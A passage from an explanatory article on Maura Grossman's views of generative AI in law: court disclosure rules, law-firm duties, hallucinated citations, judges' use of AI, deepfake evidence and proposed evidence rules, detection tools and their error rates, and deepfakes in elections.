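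But a disclosure doesn't help a judge decide which briefs to check if nearly every brief carries one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has expected a declaration in documents that contain AI-generated content. Ontario instead requires a certificate that the authorities in a factum, a written legal argument, are authentic, whatever tool the lawyer used. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar change in one US state, where filers must now verify that authorities exist and that citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

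The Ontario approach is better, and it is close to what Grossman and her co-authors wanted, since it applies across a court and does not depend on a definition of AI. It too repeats an existing duty, but it does so when the lawyer is about to file. It is not yet known whether that reduces fake citations, because the counts do not compare courts with such rules to courts without them.

### Working duties for a law firm

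In June 2024 Grossman gave Halloran practical advice for law firms, which comes down to seven duties:

- Read the terms of service before entering anything. A public chatbot's owner may train on client information or sell it. A firm buying a licence may be able to negotiate how long the vendor keeps prompts and whether it can train on them.
- Verify every citation, and read the case.
- Supervise the use of AI, and review its output like a draft from a paralegal or new associate.
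- Write down which tools staff may use and for what. A firm might allow a first draft of deposition questions but forbid research with a tool that has no training on local case law. It might also ban deepfakes and voice clones, even as jokes.
- Keep prompts, original outputs and edited versions. At least one court in northern California required lawyers to preserve their prompts, and the drafts can prove that someone reviewed the text.
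- Train everyone, including new hires, and check that they follow the policy.
- Decide what to tell clients. They probably don't care about corrected grammar, but they may care if AI drafts a pleading or an opening argument.

One piece of her advice is out of date. She said lawyers could reasonably assume that a case cited by a tool built into Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, was likely to be real, though they should still check it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools. Those rates include real cases that the tool misdescribed, so she may still be right that the cited cases are likely to exist, but a misdescribed case can also mislead a lawyer. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel and filed two false quotations and an invented piece of legal commentary,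 according to Charlotin's entry. The court removed the lawyer from the case without pay. Newer tools may do better than the ones Magesh tested, but it is still safest to check every source, whichever tool supplied it.

A written policy and training are not enough either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that his filing contained invented quotations, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his description of the cases, which was also wrong. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

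The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, a month after the interview. It supports most of her list. Managers must set clear policies, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is more specific than she was about client information. A lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering such information into a tool that learns from its inputs. Standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough, so her suggestion that a firm might use such a letter to tell clients about AI would not meet that requirement.

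In Grossman's billing example, a brief that once took 20 hours now takes five hours of editing. At an illustrative $400 an hour, the lawyer may charge $2,000 rather than $8,000. The lawyer may bill for time spent checking citations, but not for the 15 hours saved.

Hourly billing therefore gives the client the whole saving and leaves the firm with $6,000 less, so the firm has little incentive to adopt the tool. Grossman suggested agreeing on a fixed fee in advance. A fee of $5,000 would save the client $3,000 and pay the firm $1,000 for each hour worked. Opinion 512 limits this solution by warning that keeping the old flat fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster.

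### Judges who use generative AI

Grossman is more cautious about judges. In the University of Waterloo's *Generative AI and the legal system* (2024), she said she knew of at least three judges who had used generative AI to draft opinions. She objected that a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, invent material, and bring in information from outside the record, which the parties have had no chance to answer. She also said the justice system exists to give people their day before "a living, breathing, human judge".

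Human judges disagree with one another too, so inconsistency alone does not rule out using a machine. Her objection about the record is stronger. Judges have always researched the law themselves, but US judicial ethics rules generally forbid them to investigate the facts of a case. A chatbot's answer can mix legal research with facts from outside the record without the judge noticing.

Less than a year later, Grossman and five judges published guidelines through the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, list her as a co-author and present the text as the consensus of its six writers only. They would allow judges to use AI to:

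- research the law, if the tool's training included a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities
- search and summarise depositions, exhibits, briefs and motions
- create timelines
- draft routine administrative orders and standard notices
- edit and proofread draft opinions
- check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant authority
- prepare unofficial transcripts and translations
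- manage schedules and help self-represented litigants

The list does not include writing the opinion or deciding the case. A person must verify all output, and the judge alone is responsible for the result. Tools that inform bail or sentencing decisions require great caution. Judges must also watch for confidential information in prompts and for local rules that require them to disclose AI use.

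Summaries are the riskiest permitted use. A clerk can look up a doubtful citation in a minute, but has to read an entire 300-page deposition to find what its summary left out. The guidelines require verification but don't explain how a busy judge should verify a summary.

In 2024 Grossman believed that US and Canadian courts were refraining from using generative AI for decisions and drafting, but that no longer describes practice well. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, though that figure includes uses far more modest than drafting. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. In the guide *AI in Chambers* (2025), Schlegel, one of Grossman's five co-authors, stresses that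 a judge cannot delegate final responsibility. Chambers also need a checking procedure, because in both incidents the judges answered for errors that other people had introduced.

### Access to justice and floods of filings

Grossman thinks chatbots can help people who cannot afford a lawyer by drafting papers suited to their facts and jurisdiction. She also told Waterloo that a vexatious person could now use AI to file hundreds of complaints, or the same frivolous case in courts across the country.

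*Pro Se Automation*, a study of roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases that excludes suits by prisoners, found that the share brought by self-represented plaintiffs had stayed near 11% for years and then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. These plaintiffs filed 41,490 cases that year, nearly double the average before generative AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed to the increase, but the totals do not show how many of the new plaintiffs had good claims.

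The $405 federal filing fee limits the mass filing Grossman fears. Filing a hundred complaints would cost $40,500 unless the court waived the fees, as it can for poor litigants. Motions within a case usually carry no fee, so litigants who use AI to write more of them can still add to the work of judges and opponents.

Stanford HAI found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. Its researchers calibrated their detectors on filings known to contain hallucinations and on filings from before ChatGPT. That makes the estimate more credible than a raw detector score, but using a raw score against an individual would still be unfair. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. In another study, paraphrasing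 AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

Courts would do better to help people check their court filings. In 2023 Grossman, Grimm and Brown feared that self-represented litigants might never have access to the paid databases and specialised tools that lawyers use. Free alternatives now meet part of that need. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, builds tools that let anyone compare AI's legal work with court records.

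### Skills that students may not learn

This checking depends on people who can tell when a tool has misread a case. In December 2025 Grossman told Girl Power Talk that AI was "de-skilling an entire generation". She said that students who outsource their writing and problem-solving do not remember, integrate or learn, and called this a catastrophe. She cited "solid neuroscience" but named no study.

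The best-known candidate is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions, with 18 using ChatGPT, 18 a search engine and 18 neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. "Solid" is too strong a word for this study, because it was small, its participants came from universities around Boston, and brain connectivity is not a measure of learning.

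A larger experiment supports her more directly. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

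The students in the Turkish study were teenagers learning mathematics over a few sessions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for law students. But the result suggests that the harm depends on whether the tool does the exercise for the student. Berkeley Law now bars AI for most coursework, according to Hicks. The Turkish results support a less sweeping policy, in which students use tools that guide them through the work and take exams without AI.

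## Deepfakes and trust in evidence and elections

A fake recording is much harder to expose than a fake case, because no database lists the conversations people have had. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) divide AI evidence by whether the parties agree that AI made it. Both sides accept that acknowledged AI evidence came from an AI system, while unacknowledged AI evidence is evidence that one side calls genuine and the other calls an AI fabrication.

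### What existing tests can handle

A hiring tool's score is acknowledged evidence, meaning that the parties agree an algorithm produced it but argue about whether the algorithm works. US judges can already settle such disputes under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision. They ask much the same questions that Grossman would ask about the hiring tool. The vendor may claim that its program is a trade secret, and Grossman told Halloran that lawyers should allow time for that dispute well before trial.

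Courts can also use existing rules to exclude evidence that is acknowledged to be AI-generated or AI-enhanced. In *Puloka*, a court excluded an AI-enhanced video after finding that it would capture the jury's attention, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025).

These tests do not help with unacknowledged evidence. A judge can use *Daubert* to decide whether a tool works, but not whether a supervisor left a particular message.

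### The disputed voicemail

In a 2024 interview with the University of Waterloo, Grossman gave the example of an employee who says her supervisor left her an abusive voicemail and offers the recording in court. A colleague who has often spoken to the supervisor testifies that the voice is his. That is enough for the judge to admit the recording, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

The colleague may be honest, and right that the recording sounds like the supervisor, but it may still be fake. Anyone with a sample of the supervisor's voice can clone it in minutes for free.

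Rule 901 sets a lower threshold for admission than the one Grossman describes, which is "more likely than not", or slightly better than a coin toss. The rule requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what its proponent claims. The judge only has to believe that a reasonable jury could conclude that the supervisor spoke, not that he probably did.

The supervisor cannot keep the recording out of evidence just by denying that it is genuine. He has a stronger argument if the voicemail's metadata, the file's record of when and how it was created, show a time when he was having open-heart surgery. But a forger may have altered the metadata, or there may be none.

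### The proposed Rule 901(c)

Grossman and her co-authors first suggested relaxing Rule 403, which judges use sparingly to exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence. She and Grimm then proposed a new Rule 901(c). As she explained it to Halloran, the supervisor would have to show that the voicemail is as likely as not to be fake. If the employee showed it is as likely as not to be real, the judge would weigh its value as proof against the harm it could do if fake, and exclude it if the harm was greater.

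Her account leaves the supervisor's burden of proof unclear. She calls it a "preponderance", which means more likely than not, but also describes it as even odds. If he has shown that the voicemail is probably fake, it proves almost nothing, so there is little left to weigh. Weighing makes sense only when the evidence on whether it is fake is close to even.

Grossman would have the judge look for corroboration. If six other people heard the supervisor say similar things, or he wrote them in emails, the recording is safer to admit, but the employee needs it less. If the recording is all she has, the judge could defeat a truthful claim by excluding it or ruin an innocent man by admitting it. No rule of evidence can remove that dilemma, but the one Grossman and Grimm propose would require the judge to consider both risks before the jury hears the recording.

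The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, rejected the proposal in April 2024. It was not convinced that deepfakes posed a unique problem, and it asked Grossman and Grimm to try again. "They're being a little too cautious," one critic told Law360. Grimm agreed that the judiciary should move carefully but thought some change was necessary, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

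The committee has since drafted its own version of Rule 901(c), which has not been approved (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The table shows how each approach would apply to the voicemail.

| | What the supervisor must show | What the employee must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901 | Nothing specific, though he can dispute the recording before the jury | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the voice is his |
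| Grossman and Grimm's proposal, as she described it in 2024 | It is as likely as not to be fake | It is as likely as not to be real, and its value is not outweighed by the potential harm |
| The committee's draft | Enough for a reasonable finding that it is a deepfake | It is more likely than not authentic |

The committee's draft is clearer because the judge has one final question to answer. It also gives Grossman and Grimm much of what they wanted. Proof of the surgery would probably meet the supervisor's burden, and the employee would then need stronger evidence than a familiar voice, such as phone company records.

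### Where the rules stand

For evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, Grossman and Grimm wanted to amend Rule 901(b)(9), which covers the output of a process or system, to refer to validity and reliability. The committee instead drafted Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes that the committee does not intend courts to evaluate AI evidence under the older rule.

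The committee received more than 70 written comments on Rule 707. Some said there was not yet a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that unexplained AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft. A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would have to give the other side notice.

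In May 2026 the committee recommended no action on Rule 707 and planned further study of both subjects. It scheduled a symposium on the two drafts for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Neither draft was in force as of December 2026. Rule 901(c) had not gone out for public comment by May, and a new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court before it goes to Congress.

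### What a fake may do to jurors

Grossman wants judges to stop fakes early because she doubts that jurors can put a vivid recording out of their minds. She told Waterloo that jurors are 650% more likely to remember an audiovisual clip than a transcript, but gave no source. The number probably comes from the claim that, after three days, people remember 10% of what they only heard and 65% of what they both heard and saw. Trial consultants have repeated these percentages for decades and often credit them to a 1963 book on public speaking by Harold Weiss and J. B. McGrath.

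If that is the source, the figure does not support her claim. Sixty-five is 650% of ten, but 550% more than ten. The source also makes the comparison with listening, not with reading a transcript, and it concerns memory rather than belief.

In a 2026 study, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Many viewers still relied on the confession after being warned that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. This supports Grossman's concern that a judge cannot undo a fake's effect on jurors simply by telling them to disregard it.

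She also expects automation bias and confirmation bias to sway some jurors. Others may come to distrust all evidence and base their verdict on something else. She advises trial lawyers to watch for such cynics when choosing a jury.

Cynicism also helps liars, who can dismiss genuine evidence as a deepfake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. Grossman points to people implicated in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol who claimed they were not the people in the videos. Judges have so far been sceptical of such claims, but an opponent may still have to pay an expert to answer them. Both versions of Rule 901(c) would help, because a party could not trigger the inquiry with an accusation alone.

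### The case against new rules

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes. She still thinks so, according to Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). Courts faced fake double-exposed photographs in the 1860s and later adapted to Photoshop. Judges could now interpret the existing rules more strictly, for example by letting a witness authenticate a video only if the witness was at the scene. Lawyers also have a duty not to offer evidence they know to be false.

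Pfefferkorn's strongest evidence is a January 2026 survey of federal judges. Of the more than 900 who responded, 98% had never encountered a deepfake challenge. Fifteen had, and only five of those thought the committee should consider changing the rules.

The survey counts disputes, though, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. It also covers federal judges, while Grossman worries about places such as family court. She told Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, that she has heard of custody fights in which one parent offers a recording of the other "screaming at the kids". US state courts handle most such disputes, often between people who represent themselves and have no professional licence to lose.

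*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) assumes that fakes will become impossible to distinguish from genuine recordings, but argues that courts can cope because they have always relied on testimony, which is just as easy to fake. People detect lies only about 54% of the time. English and American courts once responded by barring whole classes of witnesses, including the parties, their spouses and atheists. Legislatures began dropping those bans in the 1840s, and courts now let nearly everyone testify and rely on cross-examination and other evidence to expose lies. *Deepest Fakes* proposes treating recordings the same way.

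Grossman answers that forgery is now on "an entirely different level", because telltale signs such as six-fingered hands have disappeared. Grimm told Law360 that there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". But if fakes are undetectable, experts won't help a judge much, and the judge will have to rely on the same context as the jury.

The two sides therefore agree on more than they seem to. Grossman's six witnesses and similar emails are the kind of context that Diamantis and colleagues have in mind, but the two sides disagree about whether a judge should examine it before the jury hears the recording. The historical argument is persuasive for a trial with capable lawyers on both sides, but weaker for a parent in a custody hearing who has no lawyer and does not know how to cross-examine anyone. That parent needs help checking evidence more than they need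 a new rule.

### A free detection tool

Grossman and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto direct a project at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, to build a free, open-source tool for checking evidence. The project has C$700,000 in funding over two years from November 2025, according to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. The tool's intended users range from self-represented litigants to clerks and judges, few of whom can hire an expert for every disputed photograph.

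The team is collecting genuine documents and images, pairing them with close fakes, and training models to tell them apart. It plans to add audio later. Grossman told Wilbur that the tool should give a confidence score and show what the score is based on, such as odd shadows or inconsistent metadata. The team also plans contests in which outsiders try to create forgeries that the tool fails to detect. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* describes a system that will support human judgment, not replace it. Grossman does not expect it to stop the most sophisticated criminals, but the team thinks that even a partial solution would help.

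The group published several pieces of this work in 2026. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 existing detectors and 22 test datasets in one toolkit, so that researchers can compare detectors under the same conditions. In June, Grossman and ten colleagues released *The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence*. It covers synthetic documents such as receipts and administrative records, according to PulseAugur's *New datasets tackle AI-generated evidence in legal settings*.

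*A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, presents a companion collection of photographs, with 720 authentic images and 785 manipulated ones drawn from surveillance footage, dashcams and consumer photos. In 349 of the fakes, AI changed the general scene, such as the weather or time of day. In 301, it altered a detail that could decide a case, such as a traffic light, a person or visible damage. The other 135 were entirely fabricated. The team used ordinary commercial image generators and simple prompts, as a litigant with no special skill might.

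They then tested four publicly available detectors without any extra training.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 46.9% | 22.4% |
| UnivFD | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| DRCT | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even D3, the best of them, missed more than half the fakes and did little better than chance on dashcam images. It also failed to detect some fakes that a person had refined by hand in Photoshop. These results are for older detectors, not the tool the team is building, but they show how much better that tool needs to be.

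People and chatbots are also poor at spotting fake images. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public images of the kind that appear in consumer and insurance disputes. Participants correctly judged whether an image was authentic 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called an authentic photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those generators, so a model's failure to flag an image proves very little about whether it is authentic.

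### Why a flag is not proof

Even a much better detector would have to be used carefully. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and a tool catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. It would flag 45 fake recordings and 95 genuine ones.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are right. A judge who threw out every flagged recording would exclude about two genuine ones for each fake. With D3's error rates on 1,000 photographs, only about one flag in ten would be right.

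The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are. If half of the 1,000 recordings were fake, the same 90% tool would flag 500, 450 of them correctly. A flag on the voicemail is therefore more likely to be correct if the supervisor has already shown that he was in surgery. The CIFAR tool's confidence score will mislead users who don't understand this, because no program can determine from the file alone what else the parties have proved.

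### Watermarks and records of origin

An alternative is to mark files at creation. AI companies can put a hidden signal, called a watermark, into everything their models produce, and cameras can attach a tamper-evident record of a picture's origin. Grossman told Wilbur that such measures help in some contexts, but that people can strip watermarks from fakes or add them to genuine files. She also expects a universal standard for phones and cameras to take years.

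Research on text watermarks supports her caution. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that detectors score the same text consistently, but the result changes when someone rewords the text without altering its meaning. A positive result may not identify the source, since a forger could have planted the watermark, or one model could have acquired it by training on another's output.

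Pfefferkorn points out that some cameras that record a picture's origin cost $9,000. If jurors come to expect such records, they may disbelieve honest people who took their pictures with ordinary phones.

### Elections

Grossman thinks deepfakes also threaten elections, and perhaps democracy. Her examples from the 2024 US campaign include calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters not to vote, and fake pictures of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. Trump also used the liar's dividend when he falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake, as Diamantis and colleagues recount. These cases show that people use deepfakes to try to influence voters, but they don't show that the fakes changed how anyone voted.

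Experiments suggest that video has less special power to deceive than she fears. In a 2025 article, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger reported that deepfake videos of a political scandal could convince people that it had happened, but no more often than the same false story in text or audio. When they asked people to tell real videos from fake ones, party loyalty strongly affected judgments of the real videos but not of the deepfakes. People tended to doubt real videos that were bad for their own party.

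In a 2025 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the report was in text, but the tactic largely failed against video.

Both teams collected their data before convincing AI video became cheap and common, so voters may now be easier to fool or quicker to doubt real footage. For now, the evidence supports Grossman's concern about trust more than the claim that deepfakes decide elections. Elections also lack the protection she wants for trials, because no judge can review a video before voters see it. In the US, the First Amendment makes broad bans on deepfakes difficult.

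### Skepticism without cynicism

Grossman told Wilbur that most people assume a recording is real, but that they can no longer make that assumption. She urges lawyers and judges to adopt "skepticism" but not cynicism, which means checking a recording before relying on it rather than rejecting it unchecked.

She wants lawyers to apply this to their own clients too, because "anybody can make up receipts". The advice is sound and fits a lawyer's duty of candour to the court. It also guards against the bias Barari and his colleagues found, since people are least likely to question evidence that helps their side. In the voicemail case, the employee's lawyer should ask for the original message and the phone records before filing suit, and the supervisor's lawyer should ask the supervisor where he was that day before calling the message a fake.
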